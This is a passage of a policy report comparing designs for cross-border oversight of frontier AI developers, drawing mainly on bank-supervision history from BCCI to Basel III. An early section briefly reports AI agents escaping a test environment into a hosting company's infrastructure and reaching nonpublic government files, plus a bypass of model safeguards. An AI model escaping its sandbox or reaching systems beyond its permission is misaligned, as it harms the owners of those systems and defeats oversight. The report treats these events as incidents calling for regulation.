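# International coordination among national regulators of frontier AI: colleges, networks and single global bodies

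## Three designs for overseeing frontier AI across borders

International coordination among regulators of frontier AI is the attempt by national authorities to jointly oversee frontier AI developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. These include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to set or enforce rules on companies. That power is mostly limited to its own market, but developers' products are used, and can cause accidents, in other countries too. Governments and researchers have three broad designs for overseeing developers across borders: a college of regulators that supervises one company together, a network that agrees common standards, and a single international body with powers of its own. All three have been used in finance, which is why much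 of the evidence on how they work comes from banks and markets.

### Why oversight crosses borders

Very few countries have a frontier developer to regulate. In mid-2026, American companies held the top of an index of model capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a leading Chinese model, scored 153. For frontier AI, nearly every government is therefore what bank regulators call a host. A host regulator is the regulator of any country where a company operates or people use its products, other than the country where it has its headquarters. The regulator in the headquarters country is called the home regulator.

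Host countries can still suffer the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into nonpublic files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that both incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached any customer. If a host country's rules covered only products on its market, they would not have applied to either incident. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in the programming language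 PHP, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that regulates, because both access and accidents cross borders.

A home government's remedy can also affect other countries. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users for 18 days. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a dilemma for governments in this position, because the capabilities that justify a restriction, such as finding software vulnerabilities, are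 the ones that allied countries' defenders need. It proposes a scheme to keep access open for allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure when general access closes.

Competition between governments weakens regulators too. Ho and colleagues note that the geopolitical gains from AI may make states reluctant to regulate, and that opponents of regulation already cite national competitiveness. A company that can choose where to launch can exploit this by playing one regulator off against another, but the evidence that developers do so is thin. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a December 2026 warning from Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, that some services might leave US states where compliance becomes too difficult. He was speaking mainly of smaller businesses, and of states within one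 country, so his remarks do not show a frontier developer using this leverage against a national regulator.

Duplicated work is better documented. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier models, including six US state bills and the EU's code of practice. All nine contain the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks found. But the definitions and deadlines differ. The current US bills count an event as "catastrophic" only if it causes more than roughly 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. New York sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California and the EU code vary the deadline with severity. A developer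 therefore does much the same work several times to different specifications, and each regulator reads its own version.

### Who can compel what in late 2026

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, and federal oversight is mostly voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to models, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, works by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

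But the same government forced two models offline that month. It used an export-control directive, a power that Congress did not design for AI safety. Such directives restrict who may use a model and involve no general test of whether the model is safe. Export controls also give the US government leverage over Chinese developers by restricting their supply of chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let these developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

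The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill in the House, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that in November one of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

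For now, the binding American rules on AI safety come from the states. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Illinois's S.B. 315 adds mandatory third-party evaluation. None of these laws revives the most drastic duty in S.B. 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, concerning the full shutdown of a dangerous model. States can also sue. Florida has asked a court to restrict OpenAI's future model development as part of a child-safety lawsuit, according to TLT (2026), a British law firm. The White House wants to override state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that its main attempts have been executive actions, not statutes. Foreign regulators looking for an American counterpart will therefore find a federal testing body with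 no power to compel developers, and states that can require disclosure.

The European Union has the widest binding rules. Its AI Act regulates what it calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts the strictest duties on those with "systemic risk". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) says that these provisions began to apply in August 2025 and that the Act provides for penalties. The EU enforces these provisions centrally. CSIS judges that they cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

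Britain has strong testing capacity but weak legal powers over AI. Its AI Security Institute is the best-known example of an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models, usually without power to compel or punish. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million and began to look for legal powers. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said on 12 October that the government was exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and ministers tabled an amendment a week later. Smith (2026), in the hostile commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause's reach would not be clear until after consultation and secondary legislation. According to Telecompaper's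 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government also plans to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, a restriction that excludes China and bears directly on joint oversight. At the end of November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

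China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has substantial powers over AI companies. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service is open to the Chinese public and can shape public opinion must file its algorithm and pass a security assessment, and officials can order it to suspend the service. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. They protect users in China, but a regulator in Brazil or Kenya cannot rely on them, even though people there may run the same company's models.

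The officials who know most about the models and the officials who can give orders often work in different places. The safety institutes see models early because developers give them access, and they do some testing jointly. Most other governments have less knowledge of the models and less power to give orders. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

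### College, network and single body

A supervisory college is a standing group of one company's home and host regulators, usually chaired by the home regulator. For a bank with its headquarters in London and subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Mexico, the British supervisor convenes the other two and they compare what each sees of the group. Any order to the Mexican subsidiary still comes from the Mexican authority. A college depends on supervision in the banking sense, which means continuing oversight by officials who see inside a company and use discretion. If no member has such access, the college has little to discuss.

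In a regulatory network, national regulators agree on standards for a whole industry and share information, while each keeps its own legal powers. In the Basel Committee, for example, bank supervisors from many countries agree on how much capital banks should hold, and each country then writes the standard into its own law. Until a country does so, the standard is soft law, meaning that it is not legally binding there. Networks usually add peer review, in which members assess one another's rules and practice, because embarrassment is often the only way they can penalize a member.

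A single global body is one international organisation with its own mandate to set rules, inspect or enforce. Most proposals for AI cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. This kind of checking, whether by inspection or by technical means, is called verification. The IAEA cannot close a reactor, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, and states then decide how to respond.

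These designs differ in who holds the power. The fullest map of the field sorts institutions by what they do. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies under seven models:

1. scientific consensus-building
2. political consensus-building and norm-setting
3. coordination of policy and regulation
4. enforcement of standards or restrictions
5. stabilisation and emergency response
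6. international joint research
7. distribution of benefits or access

A regulatory network belongs under the review's category of norm-setting and coordination. A single global body belongs under enforcement, or under coordination when it can write binding rules. The review has no category for colleges, perhaps because it covers proposals for new international institutions and a college is hardly an institution. Coordination is the closest fit, since the review includes some compliance monitoring there. Emergency response matters to all three designs. Joint research, shared access and scientific panels may support oversight, but they do not oversee companies.

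Real bodies mix the designs. The institute lists the IAEA under both coordination and enforcement, and asks whether AI will need similar "hybrid" institutions with a dual mandate. It also describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for jurisdictional certification, which falls between a network and a single body. An international organisation would certify that countries, rather than companies, meet its standards. National regulators would still regulate the companies, and member states would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. One claimed advantage is that fewer trade secrets would leak, because no international inspector would need to enter a company.

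### Legitimacy, speed and enforcement

The cases that follow are assessed on three aspects of legitimacy: who has a voice in a body, who can hold it to account, and whether it is competent to judge what it oversees. A body can do well on one and badly on another. Britain's institute, for example, has technical skill and answers to British ministers, but Australians have no say in what it tests. The Institute for Law & AI describes a trade-off in widening membership. A very broad body may move slowly and agree only on the weakest standards all its members will accept, while a narrow one could lead to a fractured regime or a dispute over who was left out.

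An oversight body's speed needs two measures, how long it takes to write a rule and how long it takes to react to an incident. The time taken to write a rule can be compared with how often the leading model changes. Epoch AI counted 17 models that successively led its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median one led for about seven weeks. GPT-4, before them, had led for 352 days. The count somewhat overstates the turnover, since Epoch treats any increase in score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error. Still, the year between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its duties for general-purpose models was long enough for about seven such changes. Rules tied to particular models or test scores will become outdated at that pace, though a duty to assess whatever model comes next may not.

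A national government can react much faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US directive followed on 12 June. An international body is unlikely to match three days. But the episode also shows why speed cannot be the only test. Biometric Update reports open questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it, and foreign users lost access because of a decision by a government they could not vote out.

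Enforcement powers over a developer range from demanding information to ordering changes to stopping a model. Much of the law described above grants only the first. Whether a regulator can stop a model also depends on how the developer releases it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off when ordered to. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download the weights of leading models, which are the numerical parameters that make a model work. No regulator, at home or abroad, can recall weights once they have been published.

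## Supervisory colleges for international banks

Banks spread across borders decades before AI models did, and their supervisors had the same problem, since each could see and control only the part of a bank in its own country. In a discussion of who can stop an AI developer, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that bank supervision began by agreement and only later became binding through statute. Supervisors first tried to divide the work between home and host countries, then turned to colleges after one bank easily escaped supervision under that arrangement.

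### The 1975 Concordat

In 1974 two banks, Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National in the United States, failed and caused losses well beyond their home countries. Central bank governors responded by creating the Basel Committee, with members from a dozen rich countries. In 1975 they agreed on a short paper, later known as the Concordat, that set out who should supervise a bank's foreign offices.

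The Concordat started from the rule that no foreign office of a bank should escape supervision. Host supervisors took the main responsibility for liquidity, which is a bank's ability to make payments as they fall due. Responsibility for solvency, meaning whether the bank's assets exceed its debts, depended on the office's legal form. It fell mainly to the home supervisor for a branch, which is part of the parent bank, and mainly to the host for a subsidiary, which is a separate company under local law.

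The Concordat was not legally binding. In 1983 the Basel Committee revised it to give more weight to consolidated supervision, in which the home supervisor examines a group's worldwide business as if it were one company. This requires a home supervisor with enough information about the group and some power over it, which the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) did not have.

### BCCI and its college

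BCCI began in 1972 as a joint venture between Arab shareholders and Bank of America. Its Luxembourg holding company owned two main banks, one incorporated in Luxembourg and one in the Cayman Islands, but managers ran most of the business from London. At its peak the group had about 400 offices in 73 countries. Only about 65 of its 13,700 staff and 1% of its deposits were under Luxembourg's jurisdiction. Pierre Jaans, Luxembourg's chief bank supervisor, gave these figures to European central bank governors two months after BCCI closed, according to the minutes of the Committee of Governors (1991).

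*The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report on BCCI, explains why each regulator treated the bank as another regulator's responsibility. Luxembourg did not regulate the group because BCCI did no real banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed, which was why banks went there. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, considered BCCI a foreign bank. The US Federal Reserve had no jurisdiction over BCCI's small American branches because individual states had chartered them. BCCI also divided its audit between two firms, so no outside accountant saw the whole group either.

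The Banking Act 1979 allowed the Bank of England to accept a foreign supervisor's assurance that a bank had sound managers and conducted its business prudently. The Bank relied on Luxembourg's assurance under this provision when it licensed BCCI to take deposits in June 1980, although BCCI's principal place of business was by then in Britain. Over the following years, the Bank's own officials warned in memoranda that the Bank, not Luxembourg, was in effect the main supervisor. This chronology comes from the House of Lords' *Three Rivers District Council v. Governor and Company of the Bank of England* (2001), a ruling in a lawsuit over the depositors' losses.

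Luxembourg tried to supervise the whole group between 1983 and 1985. Jaans said the attempt largely failed because BCCI cooperated poorly and his institute had little legal authority over it. He commissioned two special reports from the auditors. One found BCCI's provisions for bad loans adequate, and the other found weaknesses in its treasury but nothing alarming.

A college became practical in late 1987, when BCCI appointed Price Waterhouse as the single auditor for the entire group. Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland first met in May 1988, according to a Treasury answer to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1991). Others joined later, including Hong Kong in 1989. The college met twice a year.

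According to Jaans, the college's founders planned to do three things. They would press BCCI to set up a separate local company wherever it did significant business, so that each host would have a legal entity it could fully supervise. They would impose rules on dealings between parts of the group, to stop trouble in one from spreading to the rest. They would also meet regularly to compare notes and question BCCI and its auditors. Only the meetings took place. BCCI could delay or refuse anything the exchange of information required of it, whereas the other two aims required it to change its structure.

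The college had no authority of its own, and none of its members had authority over the whole BCCI group. Ministers nevertheless described the college as if it were a supervisor. A transcript in the John Major Archive records Major, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, assuring the Commons that a college of supervisors carried out overall international supervision of BCCI.

The college did give its members a better view of BCCI. They discussed the bank's heavy concentration of loans and the arrest of seven of its officials in Florida in October 1988 on charges that included money laundering. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, told the Commons in November 1992 that the full scale of the fraud began to emerge only once BCCI had one auditor and its regulators were meeting in a college (Hansard (1992)). Most of the credit belongs to the auditor, Price Waterhouse, which had access to BCCI's books.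 The supervisors learned of the worst problems from its reports.

In April 1990 Price Waterhouse told BCCI's board that it could not sign the 1989 accounts. It signed them later that month, after the government of Abu Dhabi expressed support. Abu Dhabi raised its stake in the group from 30% to 77%. In June Luxembourg's supervisor gave BCCI 12 to 15 months to leave the country. When the college met on 19 June, the Cayman supervisor said that if one of BCCI's two main banks had to leave Luxembourg, the other would have to leave Cayman. Both formal home supervisors were trying to stop supervising the group. Jaans said that no host authority would accept it, because of its reputation.

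The college then worked on a plan to break BCCI into three banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. The US Senate investigators condemned this in *The Regulators* as a return to the structure that had let BCCI avoid regulation. That criticism goes a little too far, because three separate companies, each with its own supervisor, would have given regulators more control than BCCI's old network of branches. Separate local companies had also been one of the college's original aims. But Abu Dhabi was to own 77% of each bank, so someone would still have had to watch the dealings between them.

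Cooperation also failed when the stakes were high. In the spring of 1990 the Federal Reserve asked the Bank of England about loans BCCI had made against shares in First American, an American bank that BCCI secretly owned. Senate investigators found that the Bank of England withheld important information because disclosure might have wrecked the rescue of BCCI and set off a run. The Bank was trying to protect depositors in Britain, but the investigators estimated that its silence delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

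BCCI was closed within months once one authority decided to act. In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a formal investigation by Price Waterhouse under British banking law. The auditors reported widespread fraud on 24 June. Four days later the Bank decided that BCCI had to close, and on 5 July it went to court for a liquidator. The college had existed for three years by then. The Senate investigators gave much of the credit to Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney. They thought an indictment from him would have brought BCCI down anyway, and that the prospect of one helped push the Bank of England into closing it.

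Sir Thomas Bingham, an appeal judge, wrote Britain's official *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992). According to the government's summary for the House of Lords (Hansard (1992)), he found that the Bank of England had been slow to impose a suitable supervisory regime and had relied on Luxembourg for too long. In a passage that one MP read to the Commons, Bingham concluded that the Bank should have made structural change a condition of BCCI's licence. Doing so might have prevented part of the fraud or exposed it much earlier.

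MPs disagreed about whether the college had been a mistake. Terence Higgins argued that BCCI should have had a single lead regulator, and that the losses would have been far smaller if it had been refused a special arrangement. Nelson replied that BCCI had deliberately played regulators off against one another, which made it hard for any single authority to supervise the whole group. Nelson was probably right that a college was the best arrangement the supervisors could form in 1988. But the Bank of England had the power to refuse a group a licence with or without a college, and another MP, Calum Macdonald, cited Bingham's view that it was obliged to do so if it could not find out how the group did its business.

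Bingham's account has limits as evidence. He held a private inquiry and could not compel witnesses, and the depositors who later sued the Bank had no representation before him. Under the Banking Act 1987, the Bank was immune unless claimants could prove that it had acted in bad faith, so they could not sue it for negligence. They could not sue the college either, because it had no legal powers or duties.

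Bingham thought the most important lesson was that the law should forbid group structures that hide a bank's business from its supervisors. The Basel Committee drew a similar conclusion in its 1992 standards. In Nelson's summary, they required every bank that opens branches abroad to have a home supervisor ready and able to supervise the whole group. Later colleges centred on that supervisor.

### How a modern college works

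Colleges became standard after the 2008 financial crisis. That November, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington and called for supervisors to set up a college for every major cross-border financial institution. The Basel Committee published good-practice principles in 2010 and surveyed home and host supervisors in 2011 and 2012 about how their colleges worked. It then issued a revised version, *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), which it said reflected "more realistic expectations" of what colleges do. Under the principles, colleges generally do not make decisions, although those in the European Union reach joint decisions on matters such as a bank's capital.

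The home supervisor first decides which host supervisors join the college. It considers how much each foreign operation matters to the group, for example by its share of the group's risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are). It should also consider how much the operation matters to the host country, for example by its local market share. The two can differ widely. Suppose a London bank's Mexican subsidiary holds 2% of the group's assets but a fifth of Mexico's deposits. Its failure could cause a national crisis in Mexico, even though the British supervisor sees it as a minor operation. The principles encourage the home supervisor to take this into account and to explain a decision to leave a host out, but the home supervisor still makes the final choice.

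The Basel Committee allowed the home supervisor to exclude some hosts because it found that members can share less as a college grows. Many home supervisors therefore run two groups. A core college brings together the supervisors of the bank's main risk-taking parts, and it can have as few as two members. A wider "universal" college includes more of the hosts, though not necessarily all. The core college sees detailed material, which may include the bank's capital and liquidity plans. The universal college mostly hears about the bank's general risks and how its supervisors work. Extra groups can cover a region or a type of risk.

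Before they exchange confidential material, supervisors usually sign memoranda of understanding. These agreements, mostly between two authorities, set out what each will share and how the other may use it and must protect it. College members that have no such agreement with each other can sign a confidentiality agreement that covers only that college. A memorandum cannot override national law, so a supervisor whose country's privacy law forbids passing on customer data must still withhold it. The committee also warned against very prescriptive agreements, because supervisors have found that these can limit what they may tell each other.

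Most of a college's work happens between meetings, by phone, email and secure websites. The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year. The home supervisor sets the agenda and records what members agree to do. One home supervisor sends host supervisors a quarterly newsletter on the bank's strategy, finances and recent audits.

The college's main joint product is a risk assessment. Each host assesses the local business, and the home supervisor draws on those findings when it assesses the group. The hosts can then use the group-wide picture in their own work. Members may also run a joint stress test, which estimates how the bank would cope with a severe shock, and some have inspected a bank's risk models together. The college agrees on what to tell the bank so that the bank does not get conflicting messages, and the home supervisor coordinates the college's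 requests for information. Host supervisors still deal directly with the bank's local managers. If those managers cannot supply what a host needs, the host asks the home supervisor, which should try to help as far as its law allows.

Members of a college keep their own responsibilities when they share work. A host supervisor that relies on another supervisor's inspection is still responsible for the bank in its own market. This keeps accountability clear, since each authority answers to its own government and courts, but it also means the college cannot impose a common remedy.

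The committee's surveys found that several colleges were sharing risk assessments, stress-test results, strategic plans and capital plans. That is far more than BCCI's supervisors had in 1988. But the surveys relied on supervisors' descriptions of their own practice, and sharing a plan does not show that anyone acted differently because of it.

### Crisis management groups

Supervisors added a separate body to deal with a bank that may fail. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, published standards for resolution, meaning the orderly restructuring or winding-down of a failing bank. Under these standards, each of the largest global banks should have a crisis management group. The group includes central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit insurers as well as supervisors, because handling a failing bank may require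 public money and legal powers that supervisors lack.

The group prepares a resolution plan while the bank is still healthy. The plan identifies which operations must keep running and which legal entities contain them. For the largest banks, it usually relies on a bail-in, in which authorities wipe out shareholders and turn some of the bank's debt into new shares. Investors then absorb the losses, and the parent can keep its foreign subsidiaries open. Members also sign an agreement on how they will cooperate over that bank.

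For banks without a crisis management group, the college draws up a crisis preparedness plan setting out what supervisors and other authorities would each do in an emergency. Some countries leave resolution planning for these banks to separate "resolution colleges". If a bank has both a supervisory college and a crisis management group, the handover between them is unclear. The Basel Committee wrote that the home supervisor judges when responsibility should pass to the group, depending on the bank's condition. Host supervisors outside the group rely on the home supervisor for updates and, at best, an overview of the plan. The committee also acknowledged that the law may prevent the home supervisor from sharing information in a crisis, when excluded hosts would need it most.

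### Fortis, Icesave and Credit Suisse

Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, was a favourable case for cooperation because Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together on the group for years and their countries were close partners inside the EU. In late September 2008, as depositors and lenders withdrew money, the governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into the group's banks, each investing in the bank in its own country. The withdrawals continued, and the joint rescue lasted less than a week. On 3 October the Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and Belgium took over the rest of the bank and sold most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

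Better information might have warned the supervisors sooner, but it would not have settled who should pay. Finance ministers made that decision with their taxpayers' money and had to defend it in their parliaments, so each government had a good democratic reason to protect its own depositors and borrowers first. Splitting the bank was the quickest way to do so.

Icesave was the online savings brand of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank. It took deposits in Britain and the Netherlands through branches, which made Iceland the home supervisor responsible for solvency and its deposit guarantee fund responsible for the first €20,887 of each saver's money. In the BCCI case, by contrast, Britain's deposit scheme had covered sterling deposits at the British offices of BCCI's Luxembourg bank, and the Bank of England recorded that payments began in April 1992. A 1994 European directive then gave the home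 country's scheme the main responsibility for foreign branches. This put the duty to pay in the same country as the power to supervise, but it depended on that country being able to afford the payments.

Iceland could not easily do so. Its three largest banks, with assets many times the size of its economy, failed within days in October 2008. The government protected deposits in Iceland by moving them into a new bank, and left Icesave's savers with claims against the old one. Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under an anti-terrorism law. Britain and the Netherlands then compensated their savers and demanded repayment from Iceland. Icelandic voters rejected the proposed repayment terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 the EFTA Court, which rules on European market law for Iceland, held that Iceland had not broken the deposit guarantee directive. It took years for Britain and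 the Netherlands to recover their money from the failed bank's assets.

A college could have told the British and Dutch supervisors more about Landsbanki's condition, but they would still have had limited power over its branches, and no college could have made Iceland pay. Better cooperation would also not have removed the problem of legitimacy, because British and Dutch savers had no vote in Iceland and Icelandic taxpayers had never agreed to insure them.

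The 2023 crisis at Credit Suisse is the best test of the system built after 2008. Swiss authorities had planned for the bank's failure with their American and British counterparts in a crisis management group, and by March 2023 they had a resolution plan they could carry out. On 19 March, after days of heavy withdrawals, the Swiss authorities instead announced that UBS, a rival bank, would take over Credit Suisse. They supported the deal with emergency legislation, central bank lending and a state guarantee against some of UBS's losses. They also wiped out about 16 billion Swiss francs of Credit Suisse bonds, while shareholders received some payment from UBS.

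The Financial Stability Board reviewed the episode later that year and concluded that the planning had given Switzerland an executable alternative to its preferred solution. It also found work still to do, including on public liquidity for banks in resolution and on legal obstacles to cross-border bail-ins. The crisis group did much of what it was designed to do, preparing an option and keeping the main hosts informed, and the takeover kept Credit Suisse's foreign businesses open. But the plan, which had taken years to prepare, did not bind the Swiss government, which chose a different solution over one weekend.

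Credit Suisse was also an easier case than Fortis or Icesave. The host governments did not have to pay for a rescue, and a sudden closure would have hurt them too, so their interests mostly matched Switzerland's, even though investors abroad lost money. The outcome therefore does not show how a crisis group would behave if the home country proposed to save its own depositors at the hosts' expense.

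In all these cases, supervisors shared information most readily when they wanted the same result and no one had to pay for it. Once there were losses to divide, governments used the powers and money they controlled directly. A strong home state usually controls the most because it has authority over the parent company, so it can choose the outcome, as Switzerland did. BCCI was different because so little of its business was in its formal home state. Britain, formally a host, made the decisive move, since it had the main offices and the legal power to close them.

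Hosts have responded by keeping more of a foreign bank's assets under their own control. One way is to give local creditors first claim on local assets. The Bank for International Settlements' *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a study of BCCI's closure, reports that American law set aside the assets of a foreign bank's US branches for those branches' creditors, while Luxembourg and British law treated the bank as a single entity. Another way is to require foreign banks to operate through local companies with their own capital, as BCCI's college had hoped to do. In 2014 the Federal Reserve ordered foreign banks with large American operations to put their US subsidiaries under a single American holding company that meets US capital rules. Local capital protects the host if the parent fails or the home government puts its own citizens first, but it also ties up money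 that the group might need elsewhere in a crisis, which can make a failure abroad more likely.

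## Networks of financial regulators

Colleges are a small part of the Basel Committee's work. It works mostly on common rules for international banks, which makes it a regulatory network. Two other relevant networks are the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. None of the three is based on a treaty, and none can give orders to a company. The Basel Committee depends on promises between regulators who check one another's rules. The Financial Stability Board relies on the authority of the G20's leaders, and the FATF relies on banks to be wary of countries it names in public.

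### The Basel Committee and its standards

The Basel Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. It expanded in 2009, when China, India and Brazil were among the new members, and again in 2014. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee's secretariat in Basel, has suspended the Russian central bank's access to meetings.

Under the charter of the Basel Committee (2018), members generally meet three times a year and decide by consensus, so one member can delay a standard. Each member sends an official senior enough to commit its institution. The committee must publish draft standards for comment, normally for 90 days, and it asks a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision to endorse major decisions. The standards are not legally binding, but members promise to adopt them by an agreed date and to let other members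 review the result.

In 2010 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's common equity, which is mainly money from shareholders and retained profits, should equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The EU put this minimum into a regulation, and the American agencies put it into federal rules. From then on, a bank that fell short was breaking EU or American law, and its supervisor could act against it. Countries may also set a higher minimum.

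*Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that many countries outside the committee also adopt its standards. One reason is that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries' bank supervision against the committee's principles. Another is that a regulator deciding whether to license a foreign bank looks at how well the bank's home country supervises it.

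Since 2012 the Basel Committee has graded its members' rules. A team from other member countries compares the national text with the Basel text, provision by provision, and grades it compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Some members resisted. According to NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50*, they feared that banks would object to a heavier burden, and some thought the exercise too mechanical. But the reviews exposed ambiguities in the committee's own standards.

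The grades have had mixed effects. China and Switzerland changed some of their rules while their reviews were under way, and both received the top grade in 2013. The EU received "materially non-compliant" in 2014, partly because it exempted many derivatives trades with non-financial companies from a capital charge, and it kept the exemption. A low grade carries no penalty, though it is embarrassing and gives domestic critics an argument.

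### Basel III from 2010 to 2026

Basel III, the committee's response to the 2008 financial crisis, is the best test of how fast a network writes rules and whether its members apply them. The early stages went quickly. Governors and supervisors agreed on the main capital requirements in September 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and G20 leaders endorsed them that November. The EU and the United States applied them to their largest banks from January 2014.

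The last part took much longer. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and supervisors had found that these models produced very different estimates for similar assets. In December 2017 the committee agreed on an "output floor" to limit the advantage a bank can gain by using its own models. A bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must calculate its capital on $72.5 billion. Members were to start applying the package in January 2022 and phase in the floor over five years. During the pandemic the committee postponed the start to January 2023.

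The EU, Britain and the United States all missed that date. The EU began applying most of the package in January 2025, with long transitional reliefs, but it postponed the rules on trading risk twice, the second time to January 2027. The Bank of England also settled on January 2027, after several earlier dates. When it announced the latest delay in January 2025, it said it wanted more clarity about what the United States would do.

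In 2023, US regulators published a draft that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by as much as 20%, according to the Hungarian news report *Lazít a Fed* (Portfolio, 2026). Banks lobbied hard against it. A softer version in 2024 would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9%, but it did not advance (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). On 19 March 2026, the agencies issued new proposals to finally implement the 2017 agreement (Freshfields, *Basel III Endgame, Take Two*, 2026). These would cut large banks' requirements by about 5%. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), they also formally rescind the 2023 framework.

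The proposals were not final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the agencies would finish shortly. Portfolio reported that she expected this before the end of the year, while EconoTimes reported that she gave no specific date. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026) explains that the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption. Even if the agencies finish in December, American banks will not start applying the package until mid-2027, five and a half years after the committee's original date.

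The American delay clearly breaks the promise to implement Basel standards on time. The 5% cut in requirements may still meet the Basel minimum, because American rules were stricter in some respects, but only a comparison of the final text with the standard can settle that. Britain waited for the United States, and the European Commission justified its own postponements by the need to keep European banks competitive. When one large member holds back, others have a reason to do the same, and the Basel Committee cannot stop them.

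In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced nude images of real people, *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Bennett, 2026) proposed a Basel-style arrangement for online safety regulators. Bennett argued that regulators could agree on how and when a company assesses its risks, even if their countries disagree about which content is illegal. A company would then gain more by complying with any one country's rules and risk more by breaking them. This is a sensible start because it needs no new treaty. Bennett also claims that coordination in Basel prevents multinational banks from playing regulators off against each other, but the history of the 2017 package shows that banks can still exploit differences between countries. He recognises a more immediate problem too. Regulators had done little to coordinate their action against xAI, the company behind Grok, and during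 the crisis they had not shared intelligence, which common standards would not have supplied.

### The Financial Stability Board

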